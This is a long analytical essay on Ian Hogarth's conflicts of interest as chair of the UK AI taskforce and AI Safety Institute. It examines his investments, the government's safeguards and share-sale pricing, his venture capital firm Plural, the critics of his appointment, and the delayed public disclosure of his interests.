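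The best-known praise for the appointment came from Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He gave evidence alongside Hogarth at the Lords hearing in September. When a peer asked the other witnesses about the taskforce, Brooks said that his company welcomed it and "particularly" welcomed "Ian's appointment" to lead it.

Hogarth had invested in Stability AI. The UK government's register of his interests, first published in October 2024, listed it with Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera as the four companies whose business fell directly within the taskforce's scope. Brooks did not mention the shareholding when he praised the appointment. When the committee's chair asked Hogarth about conflicts of interest later in the hearing, Hogarth said he had invested in "some of these companies" but did not name any. He also implied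 that he had not finished selling his shares. Peers who had not looked into his investments would have had no reason to discount Brooks's praise.

Brooks's polite remarks about Hogarth are limited evidence of support, since people are usually polite about the witness sitting next to them. He spent most of his answer on what he thought the government was getting wrong. He pointed out that France had committed €40 million to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt, and €500 million to wider work on language models. The British government was concentrating on frontier models, which by his count came from no more than four companies, all based around San Francisco. This criticism served Stability AI's commercial interest, since the company published open models. But a company that expected favours from Hogarth would probably not have criticised his taskforce's main subject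 in front of him.

Within three months of the announcement, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Conjecture and Stability AI had all praised Hogarth publicly without mentioning that he was or had been a shareholder. Clark was not writing on Anthropic's behalf, and Hogarth had already disclosed his stake in that company in the *Financial Times*. Even so, anyone looking for the industry's view of him would have found praise from three of the four companies that DSIT considered most affected by his conflict of interest.

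The three companies Hogarth part-owned wanted different things from him. Conjecture wanted to ban the largest training runs, which would have threatened Anthropic's business, while Stability AI wanted more public money for open models. He could not have pleased all three, so anyone who suspects him of favouritism has to explain which company he favoured.

### Objections to an investor in charge

The objection to an investor as chair is that someone with money in the field may, even in good faith, favour their own financial interests when deciding which models to test first, how bluntly to report the results and which companies to treat as partners. Selling a few shareholdings only partly meets this objection if the chair keeps working as a technology investor, because that career depends on good relations with founders and other investors.

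Few people seem to have published this objection about Hogarth in particular. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, told him that there had been "questions about conflicts of interest". But she thanked him for leaving industry to take a public role, and thought that the government would inevitably face conflicts when it recruited people from industry and should simply manage them.

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, The Citizens published the main investigation into the private interests of the taskforce's members. The Citizens is a non-profit group of journalists concerned with democracy, data and disinformation. In a short PDF, the group described the taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and profiled four people.

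| Person | Position | Links that The Citizens reported |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Member of the advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; had advised Open Philanthropy, a funder in the effective altruism movement |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First, whose backers included two founders of DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | Member of the advisory board | Founded the research institute Mila, which had received $10 million from Google since 2016; co-founded an AI company that sold for $230 million |
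| David Krueger | Researcher on the taskforce | Had received about $2.3 million in grants from effective altruist funders |

The Citizens mentioned Hogarth only to quote a government press release, in which officials said that he and DSIT were responsible for identifying and dealing with his conflicts of interest. The group then asked whether the same applied to everyone else. In effect, it treated the chair's arrangements as the standard for his colleagues without examining whether they worked. It made no finding about what he owned and did not mention his shares in Anthropic, which he had disclosed six months earlier.

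On 30 October, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a version of the same investigation with some new material. DSIT had not replied when asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The question was fair, since Tech Monitor had reported in June that members would face rules similar to Hogarth's as they joined. Officials had promised in the taskforce's progress report that all appointments would comply with DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but DSIT did not explain what this meant in practice. The article also disclosed that Ought, an organisation on whose board Christiano sat, had received $5 million from a fund of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

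The Byline Times article contains no finding about Hogarth's holdings. It mentions him near the end, in a shortened version of the official statement that omits DSIT and makes him seem solely responsible for policing himself. The original statement made him and DSIT jointly responsible. Byline Times also wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million, while The Citizens' PDF said only that he had received funding. Grants to academics normally pay for students, staff and equipment.

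Both versions document real connections, but neither shows that a connection affected a decision. The Citizens argued that ties to large technology companies and to effective altruism explained why the summit would concentrate on extreme risks. But Sunak may have become interested in those risks first and then looked for people who understood them, in which case the members' backgrounds would be a result of the agenda.

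Clifford's later career gives the investigation some support, though it is not evidence about Hogarth. Clifford resigned as chair of the research agency ARIA in September 2026, after an MP raised a concern about his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He said he did not want the job to distract from the agency's work. The Citizens had been right to ask about his closeness to AI companies, although it had worried about a different company and he took the Anthropic job three years later.

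The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, criticised Hogarth by name in an essay from early 2024 that discussed his 2018 blog post "AI Nationalism". In the post, he had predicted an AI arms race between countries and asked whether the UK should have stopped Google from buying DeepMind in 2014, or should now buy it back. The institute called his prediction "prescient" but his question "misframed", because DeepMind had relied on American venture capital from early on and may never have been independent. It argued that governments worried about the UK's place in the race had neglected to ask what sort of AI industry would benefit the public.

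The same essay briefly warns that the AI Safety Institute might become a provider of "voluntary services to large incumbent companies". A chair with no investments would have faced the same risk of this form of capture. If companies decide which models to submit, and a public body tests them at public expense, the companies get useful advice and some political credit while giving up very little.

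### Distant catastrophe and present harms

The Citizens also objected to the subject of the taskforce's work, accusing the government of preparing for a "far-off apocalypse" while biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation were already doing damage. It suggested that talk of doom suits the largest companies because it distracts from their present failings and makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

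The suggested motive does not fit Hogarth well, since the remedies in his essay would have hurt the leading companies most. The complaint about priorities is harder to dismiss. People can already identify the victims of a biased system and measure the harm, but estimates of extinction risk rest largely on judgement. Ministers also have limited time and money, so attention to one problem tends to leave less for others.

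AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, restated this position in 2025 without mentioning Hogarth. It took long-term risks seriously but opposed focusing only on AGI. It argued that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, received outsized resources because they suited Silicon Valley's ambitions.

Clark had answered this complaint in July 2023. He thought tests for bias and other effects on society mattered, but ranked them below tests for dangerous capabilities. Universities, companies and think tanks were already working on bias, he argued, while only a government could check a model's output about weapons against classified information. He accepted that there was a credible case for doing both, since harms that start inside a model go on to affect society. This division of labour makes sense,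 though critics would expect a founder of a frontier AI company to argue for it.

Hogarth rejected the view that the dangers he put first were distant. He told the Lords that he was dealing with national security risks first and would build up other work alongside. He gave the example of WannaCry, a 2017 cyber-attack that cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. An AI model that helped criminals carry out such attacks would harm patients quite soon. This answers critics who said the taskforce cared only about science fiction, but not those who said it neglected bias and disinformation.

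Orlowski (2023) criticised the government on different grounds, arguing that it was worrying about something that did not exist. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, published in the online magazine *spiked*, he compared fear of killer AI to a conspiracy theory for the upper classes. He noted that the government's 2021 AI strategy had covered existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages. He believed that nothing had happened since to justify the change, and that technology advisers and wealthy effective altruists had simply won over the politicians. Like The Citizens, he named Clifford as an example. He did not name Hogarth, though he repeatedly mocked the idea of "god-like" AI.

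Orlowski and The Citizens both thought ministers were listening to the wrong people, but they disagreed about what ministers should do instead. The Citizens wanted action on the harms of existing AI, while Orlowski wanted ministers to repair roads and shorten hospital waiting lists. He also scoffed at the idea that language models might soon replace lawyers, journalists and doctors, and doubted that AI had made much progress at all. That part of his argument has aged badly, but his account of groupthink does not depend on it. A Whitehall insider had told him that questioning the new consensus could end a career. This is one anonymous remark, but if it was accurate, officials had a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

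Sunak tried to satisfy both camps. Heale reported that in a speech the week before the summit, Sunak announced that the new AI Safety Institute would study "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. When the Labour government renamed the institute in February 2025, it stressed that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Hogarth insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security". But Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had also worked on social questions, such as the manipulation of public opinion and the risk of biased AI in transport and emergency services, and had invited applications for research grants on them.

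Critics can read Hogarth's statement as an admission that present harms never mattered much to the institute, while supporters can point to the projects that Fortune listed. Hogarth's recollection of the institute's history was at best selective, but he was speaking for a new government that wanted the emphasis on security, so the statement is poor evidence of what he had wanted in 2023.

### An unadvertised choice

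The last group of critics objected to how ministers had made the choice. Sanchez-Graells asked in June what process they had followed. In October, The Citizens called for more openness about how the government had picked the taskforce's members and asked why it had not included researchers with a different outlook on AI. At the Lords hearing, Baroness Harding remarked that the advisory board had no ethicist or anyone from civil society.

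The objection to appointing Hogarth without an open competition would stand even if he had been the best person for the job, because a competition would have let people with other views of AI apply. He then recruited staff partly through his own following, but the application form was open to anyone and listed experience of research into the effects of AI models on society among the skills wanted.

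Lawrence gave the Lords a practical reason for wanting a wider range of people. He argued that technical fixes rarely work on their own, citing Wikipedia as an example. Many people expected it to be full of falsehoods when it began, but it became fairly reliable because volunteer editors check one another's work and follow agreed procedures, not because of clever software. If AI is similar, a team of mostly machine-learning specialists could measure what a model can do and still misjudge how much harm it will cause.

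### Where the readings part

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much weight a government should give to an uncertain catastrophe when other people are suffering harm already. No evidence about Hogarth would settle them. Three others turn on facts:

- Did the safeguards that he agreed with DSIT end his financial interest in the companies the taskforce dealt with, or did part of it survive through Plural and other funds?
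- Did the public learn enough about his interests, and early enough for anyone outside government to judge the arrangements while they still mattered?
- Did his appointment change what the taskforce worked on, or would it have followed much the same course under another chair?

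## Whether the safeguards removed the financial conflict

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) decided that four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and kept those in Stability AI under an arrangement that bars him from any personal gain. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which DSIT had not placed in scope.

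| Company | What it did | In scope | What became of his shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developed the Claude language models | Yes | Sold |
| Conjecture | Researched ways to keep powerful AI under control | Yes | Sold |
| Lakera | Made software to protect AI applications from attack | Yes | Sold |
| Stability AI | Released image and language models that anyone could download | Yes | Kept, with no personal gain |
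| Faculty | Built AI systems for businesses and public bodies | No | Sold |

DSIT does not define "in scope" in the register, but the UK government gave a strong hint in its June 2023 press release, where its example of the safeguards was the sale of "personal holdings in companies building foundation models or foundation model safety tools". Anthropic and Stability AI built foundation models, while Lakera and Conjecture worked on making them safe. Stability AI's head of public policy told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that, by some estimates, the company's Stable Diffusion model accounted for about 80 per cent of AI-generated images worldwide.

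Faculty mostly applied AI to its clients' problems, so it fell outside that description. DSIT gives no reason for the sale, but a likely one is that Faculty worked for government departments and could easily have become a supplier to the taskforce.

DSIT says very little about the Stability AI arrangement. Hogarth may have promised any proceeds to charity or signed the profit over to somebody else. Either would remove his financial reason to want the shares to rise. He would still be a shareholder, perhaps with a vote and access to the information the company sends its investors. An outsider could see a conflict in that, though a much weaker one than if he stood to make money.

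### What Hogarth agreed to

In an October 2023 letter to Baroness Stowell, Munby (2023) wrote that she and Hogarth had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail. The remedy for each one depended on the company's business and how he held the investment, so she had evidently considered funds as well as shares. In its summary of the mitigation agreement, DSIT calls the listed terms the "principal requirements", which suggests that there are others.

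The most important term is that Hogarth would not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. This goes further than recusal, because it removes the shareholding instead of only keeping him out of decisions that affect it. Stability AI is formally an exception, but DSIT seems to have decided that holding shares he could not profit from was nearly equivalent to holding none.

Hogarth also agreed to stand aside from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. This mattered mainly for the investments he was allowed to keep. For example, if the taskforce had wanted to hire a data company that he part-owned, someone else would have had to choose the supplier.

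Hogarth also promised not to share non-public information from his role with outside interests. Such information could be valuable, since the AI Security Institute tests leading models before the public can use them. But an investor can use information without sharing it. For example, a test might show that the next generation of models would draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer. A venture capitalist who knew this could turn down start-ups that the new models were about to overtake, without telling anyone the reason.

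The Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which applied to Hogarth, forbids the misuse of official information for personal gain, so the conduct in this example would break the rules anyway. But it would be hard to detect. Investors reject most of the companies they see, usually for several reasons, and nobody could easily show that one of those reasons was based on information from a government laboratory.

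The last published term covers Plural, where Hogarth continued to work. He agreed to stand aside from the firm's decisions on buying or selling shares in companies directly within the institute's scope. An exception applies where he is a "minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle", such as another firm's fund.

### The June 2023 price

DSIT applied an unusual rule to the sales. It calculated the price of the shares as of June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, rather than when he sold them.

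Private shares take time to sell, and a chair could affect their value in the meantime. A good result in a government safety test might help a company raise money at a higher valuation. People would wonder whether the chair had influenced the result, even if he had nothing to do with it.

Suppose Hogarth had owned shares worth £100,000 in June 2023 and sold them a year later, when their market price had tripled. Under the rule, he would have received £100,000 instead of £300,000, and the buyer would have gained the other £200,000. He would not have profited from anything that happened to the company after he took office, whether or not he had influenced it.

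He still keeps whatever he gained before then. If he paid £20,000 for those shares, he makes a profit of £80,000. That seems fair, since he earned it as a private investor, before he had any public power to abuse.

The rule works less well when a price falls. If the shares had dropped to £50,000, no ordinary buyer would have paid £100,000 for them, and Hogarth would have had to accept less or keep them. Until each sale went through, he may therefore have had some reason to want the company to keep its value, but not to want it to grow. A fall in value might also explain why he still has his Stability AI shares, but this is a guess.

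The date the fixed-price rule took effect also matters. Hogarth was still selling in September 2023, three months into the job, and a month later Munby wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" the safeguards. According to DSIT, the mitigation agreement has been in effect since 14 June 2023. If it included the fixed price from the start, the slow sales did little harm, because he could not benefit from any growth in the shares. If he and Munby added the fixed price later, he spent some months as chair with an ordinary shareholder's interest in Anthropic. The government did not mention a fixed price in its June press release, and neither did Munby in her October letter. In its summary, DSIT seems to describe a single agreement that applied throughout, but it does not explicitly say so.

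A recent price was available for Anthropic, which had just raised $450 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Orrick's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023) announced on 5 June, a week before Hogarth's first term began, that the law firm had advised on the deal. Kate Clark's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* had reported the $4.1 billion figure while Spark was still putting the money together. Valuing a small private company involves a lot of judgement, and DSIT does not state what price it used for Conjecture and Lakera or who worked it out.

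### What the sales cost him

In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. A few days later, Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, reported that the company had taken the first formal step towards listing on the stock market.

Anthropic was by then worth about 235 times as much as in mid-2023. If an early shareholder's stake had stayed the same size, £100,000 of shares would have grown to about £23.5 million, ignoring exchange-rate changes. But stakes shrink because a company creates new shares each time it raises money. The May 2026 round alone gave the new investors about 6.7 per cent of Anthropic. If all the rounds since mid-2023 had together halved an early shareholder's stake, the £100,000 would have become about £11.8 million, or about £7.8 million if they had cut it by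 two-thirds.

Hogarth probably gave up at least several million pounds for every £100,000 of Anthropic shares he sold. The size of his stake has not been published. He had called himself a "small shareholder", but even £10,000 of shares would have grown to roughly £1 million had he kept them.

Only part of this loss comes from the pricing rule, which cost him the rise in the shares' value between June 2023 and the day he sold. Outsiders cannot calculate that amount without the sale date. The rest comes from no longer owning the shares, and he would have lost that even if he had sold at the full market price. All the sales were complete by February 2025, when DSIT last updated the register, so the largest part of Anthropic's growth may well have come after he sold.

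Hogarth told the Lords in September 2023 that selling had been "a reasonably expensive thing to do", though he could not have known these figures then. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then disposing of "a load of valuable positions". He gave no amounts, but Anthropic's later growth makes his account easy to believe. Anyone who wanted above all to profit from AI in the summer of 2023 would have declined the job and kept the shares.

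Hogarth's financial sacrifice is good evidence of his motives but much weaker evidence that no conflict remained, since a person can give up one financial interest and keep another. His working without pay doesn't show this either. He did the unpaid job on top of his day job, so he still depended on his business for a living. A paid, full-time chair could have taken leave from Plural.

### The unknown buyers

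A buyer who pays a fixed price below the market price gains the difference, which in the example of the £100,000 stake is £200,000 on the day of the sale. With Anthropic shares, the gain could have been far larger by now.

DSIT has not named any of the buyers. They might have been other investors, or the companies themselves, which sometimes buy back shares. If a buyer had been a relative or business partner of Hogarth's, the profit would have gone to someone close to him, and he might have expected a favour in return. There is no sign that this happened, and Munby, who was trying to remove Hogarth's conflicts, had good reason to ask who was buying. Still, DSIT could settle the question by stating that the buyers had no connection with Hogarth, without naming them or disclosing a price.

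The companies may also have been involved in the sales. Private companies can often block a transfer of their shares or insist on being offered them first. If Anthropic had such a right, Hogarth needed its cooperation to sell his shares around the time the taskforce was asking it for early access to its models. This is a minor concern, and keeping the shares would have been worse.

Once Hogarth had sold, it made no difference to the taskforce whether he had owned £5,000 or £5 million of Anthropic. The missing stake sizes matter only for assessing the conflict while he was waiting to sell and for judging how much he gave up.

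### Investments held through a fund

The pricing rule applies to shares that Hogarth could sell himself. It doesn't work for a venture capitalist's interest in a fund.

Suppose a fund owns £10 million of shares in an AI company in June 2023, and their value triples. The fund has gained £20 million. If it has already paid its investors back, its partners take 20 per cent of that gain, or £4 million, as carried interest. A partner entitled to a quarter of the carried interest receives £1 million. That partner never owned shares in the company, so has none to sell at the June 2023 price. Recusal from discussions about the company doesn't change the payment.

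These figures are invented, because neither Plural's terms nor Hogarth's share of its profits is public. But the example shows why recusal at Plural would not by itself have removed a financial conflict. The partners would also have had to exclude him from the profits on that one company, so that his £1 million went to someone else. Firms can write such exclusions into their agreements, although this is awkward when carried interest depends on the results of the whole fund.

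Hogarth may have agreed to give up his economic interest in the companies concerned, but the published summary of his agreement is ambiguous. DSIT writes that he would recuse himself from decisions about Plural's investments in companies that are in scope "and any direct economic interest in such companies". This could mean that he stands aside from decisions about the firm's shares and any shares of his own. It could also mean that he gives up the economic interest itself, perhaps including his share of the profit on Plural's investments (carried interest). The second reading would remove most of the remaining conflict, but "recuse" is an odd verb for giving up money, and DSIT may not count carried interest as "direct". Munby's assurance that she had reviewed his indirect holdings makes it likely that the full agreement deals with this question.

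The exception for passive investors is easier to defend. If an investor puts £50,000 into another firm's £50 million fund, they own 0.1 per cent of it. If the fund holds £2 million of shares in an AI company and the shares triple in value, the investor gains £4,000, or £3,200 after the managers take their 20 per cent. A gain that small seems very unlikely to sway a public official's decision, and the investor may not know that the fund owns the shares.

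But the exception has no published limit on size. Someone who puts £1 million into a £20 million fund owns 5 per cent of it and is still a passive investor with a minority stake. If that fund had £5 million in an AI company whose value rose tenfold, the investor would gain £2.25 million before the managers' share and £1.8 million after it. A cap of, say, 1 per cent of a fund would have kept the sensible part of the exception. Munby may have checked each amount and found them all trivial, in which case no cap was needed.

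Carried interest has since caused trouble for another government appointee, Suzanne Ashman, who came from venture capital to be managing partner of the Sovereign AI Fund. *Revealed* (Williamson, 2026), an investigation for the news site The Nerve, drew on financial declarations that Ashman's department had attached to an email by mistake. It reported that she still held carried interest in 17 fund vehicles set up by her former employers. Three of them related to CuspAI and Olix, AI companies that the public fund had also backed. Ashman acknowledged in her declaration that the value of her funds "depends on the performance of the underlying portfolios".

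She has more exposure to financial conflicts than Hogarth did in one way, because she runs a body that invests public money in companies, while his mostly studied them. But she had left her firm, while he remained a partner in his and kept making new investments.

### Plural's AI companies

DSIT has not published a full list of the AI companies that Plural backed while Hogarth was chair, and the public names come from several sources. City AM mentioned Robin (also known as Robin AI), which makes software for legal contracts. DSIT's register lists Hogarth's own directorships, some of which come with shares. The companies include Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which is developing optical links between the chips in AI data centres. He is also a director of Proxima Fusion, which works on fusion, and chairs Phasecraft, which works on quantum software, but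 both fields were well outside the taskforce's subject.

None of these companies is among the four that DSIT placed in scope, which makes sense under the test in the press release. Robin and Unitary applied AI to particular tasks, and Oriole worked on hardware. They still had some stake in the taskforce's work. A company that builds its product on somebody else's language model gains if such models come to market quickly and loses if regulators delay them. A maker of data-centre equipment benefits when developers train ever larger models. These effects are small and apply to thousands of companies. If they disqualified a chair, hardly anyone with investments in technology could serve.

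Robin AI co-founder James Clough was among those who praised Hogarth's appointment in June 2023. If Plural already owned its shares in Robin by then, Clough was praising one of his own company's backers, which makes his praise weaker evidence of how the industry saw Hogarth.

The entry for procurements in DSIT's register is "None declared". Taken at face value, this means that Hogarth had no contracts to declare up to February 2025. The entry wouldn't show whether one of his companies had taken part in research with the institute or advised it informally, and it doesn't cover the last ten months of his third term.

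Plural restructured during that term. City AM reported that the firm had moved its headquarters from London to Estonia that February. A new company, AS Plural Estonia, became the sole owner of the British management company that Hogarth had part-owned. Plural said that it wanted to "maximise operational efficiencies and flexibility" and that its British operations would continue. City AM mentioned the move alongside reports of investors leaving Britain for fear of higher taxes, but Plural did not give tax as a reason.

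The move was awkward for someone whose public job was partly about British strength in AI, but it had little bearing on the conflict of interest. Hogarth may have exchanged his stake in the British company for one in its new Estonian parent, which would leave his financial position much the same. City AM did not report what he owns in the parent.

By late 2026 Plural had also raised a €1 billion fund to invest in European technology, including defence, fusion, space and AI infrastructure, according to Disrupts' *Plural raises €1bn fund to back European frontier tech champions*. At the usual rates, a fund of that size would bring in about €20 million a year in fees, and if it doubled its investors' money, the partners would share around €200 million. Only some of that would come from AI, and Hogarth's third term had ended before late 2026. If he is still chair, though, he has a larger financial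 interest in European technology as a whole than he did in 2023, and selling individual shares would not change that.

### Decisions other than buying

The published recusal at the institute covers procurement, which is a small part of its work. The institute also decides which models to test and how to report the results. It advises ministers, works with companies to improve their safeguards and has more than £15 million to award in research grants. A chair who owned part of an AI developer could help that company in any of these ways without the institute buying anything.

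The sales mostly resolve this objection. After Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, he had none of his own in those companies that could gain value from a favourable test report. The fixed price protected the taskforce while he waited to sell, provided that it applied from the start. He could not profit from Stability AI. The narrow wording would therefore matter only if he had another interest in a company that the institute tested or advised, and Plural is the obvious place to look for one.

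The published terms would stop Hogarth from favouring a company with Plural's money but not from favouring it in his public role, which is the greater danger. If Plural's other partners were deciding whether to invest in a company that builds foundation models, he would have to stay out of their decision. But if the institute then considered testing that company's model, he could take part, because testing is not procurement.

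In such a case Munby could have pointed to DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy, which she said applied to the taskforce as it did to the rest of the department. Such a policy would normally require an official to declare the interest and step back. The lopsidedness may also have been harmless, if Plural never invested in a company that was in scope and DSIT included the term as a precaution.

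### DSIT as the only judge

All these safeguards depended on which companies counted as in scope. Hogarth had to give up his holdings in companies on the list. He could keep his holdings in other companies, and had to stand aside only if the taskforce wanted to buy something from one of them. Munby and Hogarth drew up the list together, and no outside body is known to have checked it.

In his *Financial Times* essay, Hogarth named the defence company Helsing as one of his investments. Helsing develops AI for military use, and the taskforce put national security first from the beginning. Yet DSIT does not list Helsing among the investments that were in scope, nor does it record a sale. He may have sold the shares before June, but more probably they are among the unnamed "financial interests" that DSIT judged to be unrelated to the institute's work. That judgement is reasonable, because the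 taskforce studied the dangers of general-purpose models and did not buy or assess weapons. But a reader who had seen only the words "AI" and "security" might have considered Helsing in scope, and DSIT has not explained which investments it counted as in scope or why. DSIT also does not name the companies in which Hogarth's wife had invested, all of which it considered out of scope.

The overlap between Hogarth's interests and the institute's work could also change. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he listed child sexual abuse among the risks on which it would concentrate. Unitary detects harmful material online, so its work was now closer to the institute's than it had been in 2023. DSIT updated the register ten days after the renaming. It listed the same four companies as before and left Unitary among Hogarth's directorships, with no safeguard specific to it. Officials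 had promised "regular checks and controls" for this kind of change. They may have carried out a check and reasonably concluded that moderating videos and testing frontier models are different things, but they do not appear to have published the outcome of any check.

In DSIT's defence, somebody had to make these judgements, and a Permanent Secretary is a better choice than most. Munby was a civil servant with no known stake in the companies, and she could see details of Hogarth's finances that no committee could reasonably have demanded in public. Hogarth told the Lords that both of them had tried to be "whiter than white", and the sale of his stake in Faculty supports this, since the agreement did not require it. But Munby's department needed the taskforce to succeed and the Prime Minister had already announced its chair, so it would have been hard for her to conclude that his conflicts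 were too serious to manage.

Outsiders can reject an arrangement that a department has approved, as happened with Matt Clifford. The responsible department had reviewed his plan to work for Anthropic while chairing ARIA, and had agreed that he would step back from any business where a conflict could arise. ARIA was a paying customer of Anthropic, which said that he had no part in their commercial discussions. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he announced his resignation as chair five days after starting the job. Nobody alleged that he had done anything improper, but MPs did not accept that recusal was enough. Hogarth's arrangement was much stricter, because he sold his Anthropic shares whereas Clifford was on the company's payroll, but it never faced the same scrutiny.

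Because DSIT has closed, it is also unclear who would check Hogarth's interests if he is still chair. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, but the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade reviewed Clifford's arrangement, and Williamson found that it holds Ashman's declarations.

### After he leaves office

Munby told the Lords that the standard business appointment rules would apply to the taskforce's members when their terms ended. Under these rules, people who leave government must ask permission before taking certain outside jobs, for up to two years in senior cases. The government can impose a delay or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying former colleagues. The rules are meant to stop officials from doing favours for a future employer or selling what they have learned.

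Rishi Sunak, who appointed Hogarth, has since taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web cited a warning from Tom Brake, head of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, about people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government. He thought this could make it harder for the state to argue for caution later.

The rules suit an official who leaves Whitehall for a company better than they suit Hogarth. He never left Plural, so he would not need permission to return to it, but he would have to apply before taking a new post at Anthropic. The rules cover jobs, not shareholdings, so they would not obviously stop him from investing in AI developers again. The mitigation agreement prevents him from owning Anthropic shares while he is chair, but once he has left and the company is publicly listed, he could buy them at the market price.

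## Whether enough was disclosed, and soon enough

Sixteen months passed between the announcement of Hogarth's appointment and the day the government named the investments that conflicted with it. In that time the public could find out some of what he owned, but very little about the terms he had accepted.

### The press release and the hearing

The UK government addressed Hogarth's interests in two notes to editors at the foot of its press release of 18 June 2023. It said that he had agreed to safeguards, which would apply from the start of his role, and that he would sell some personal holdings. The notes gave no company names and no deadline. They also didn't mention Plural, which appeared in the release only as part of his business experience.

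Anyone prepared to search could fill some of the gaps. Hogarth had named Anthropic and Helsing in the *Financial Times* two months earlier. In December 2023, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee looked up his investments on his personal website and, for Conjecture, on Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups. It cited both in its February 2024 report on large language models (House of Lords, 2024). *The Telegraph* and Politico had written about Hogarth in September 2023, but no newspaper seems to have named all four in-scope companies before the government did. Even a reader who had found every holding could not have known which ones officials considered a problem, or which he had already sold.

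Hogarth first answered questions about his conflicts of interest in public on 12 September 2023, when he gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee. Baroness Stowell, its chair, asked how he was managing them, and "particularly the business that is still investing" in start-ups' new technologies. She can only have meant Plural. Hogarth replied that he and Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary, had gone through every investment he had made and agreed on remedies such as sales. He did not mention Plural, and Stowell did not press him on it.

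She did press him on publication. She said that as much openness as possible was in his own interest, and that if the department had published nothing, she might write to the Technology Secretary to suggest it. Hogarth said he would welcome that and any other scrutiny. But he also said that the companies were commercial organisations, and that the way they were handling the sales was a reason to wait "until it is all done".

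By mid-September the public knew that Hogarth was selling shares and had not finished, but still did not know which shares, or what he had agreed to do about his venture capital firm.

### The correspondence with Munby

Ten days later, Stowell wrote to Munby rather than to the minister. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, a dated list of the inquiry's publications, shows that the committee published her letter the same day. Munby replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and would not be appropriate to publish. She offered a summary of the approach and a meeting to discuss the details.

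Her position was firmer than Hogarth's. He had suggested that publication should wait until after the sales, while she ruled out publishing the statement as a whole and gave no date for releasing anything later. But her letter was the first public confirmation that a signed agreement existed and that it dealt with indirect holdings as well as shares. It also showed that she was still putting safeguards in place four months after the government had said they would apply from the start. The committee published the letter on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley Park summit opened.

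The committee accepted the offer of a meeting and spoke to Munby in private. The House of Lords report says that members were "reassured by the seriousness" with which the government treated the issue. It commends Hogarth for accepting a financial loss, and adds that there was no suggestion of a link between his investments and the later changes in AI policy. This is the best evidence that the arrangement could withstand outside questions, but the report does not say that Munby showed the peers the agreement itself. They could not pass on what she had told them, so everyone else had to rely on their impression.

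The meeting did not persuade them that the public knew enough, either. Stowell wrote to Munby again on 30 November. The committee's report cites that letter for the argument that more openness at the outset would let people entering public life answer questions about their finances directly and confidently. It complained that, in Hogarth's case, the government had set no deadline for confirming that the safeguards were complete and had released too little about what kinds they were.

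The committee recommended that for senior AI roles the government should first publish general information about the safeguards and then, within six months of the appointment, publish a statement that they were complete. Under that rule, the statement on Hogarth's safeguards would have been due in December 2023.

Donelan (2024), then Technology Secretary, sent the committee the government's response in April. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*, the response said that everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts, which the institute then handled under a process the Permanent Secretary had agreed. Staff were therefore disclosing conflicts to their employer, not to the public as the committee had asked.

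In her reply of 2 May, Stowell (2024) said she was "disappointed" that ministers had not publicly committed to stronger protection against capture, which she thought had to go beyond declaring interests. She warned that even an unfounded perception of closeness between technology leaders and AI policymakers could do lasting damage to public trust. Her letter did not return to the six-month statement. By then the institute's chair had been in office for almost 11 months, and his declaration was still not public.

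### What prompted the register

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published Hogarth's register of interests on 18 October 2024, 16 months after it announced his appointment and eight weeks before his first term ended. The public could now read which four companies had been in scope, what had happened to his shares in them, how DSIT had set the sale price, and what he had agreed about Plural.

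The government does not appear to have explained why it published the register then. The most likely trigger is a Freedom of Information request about Matt Clifford and Saul Klein, two other shareholders in the AI company Faculty who also held government posts. DSIT's *Response* (2024) shows that the request, sent on 12 September 2024, asked for their declarations. DSIT replied on 10 October that Klein's interests were already in its annual report. Clifford's were not, and DSIT published them that day, "recognising the wider public interest".

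DSIT (2024) then opened a web page for its appointees' registers on 14 October and added Hogarth's four days later. The request had not mentioned him, although he too had owned shares in Faculty. But once officials had accepted the public interest in the declaration of one ministerial appointee working on AI, they would have struggled to justify withholding the chair's.

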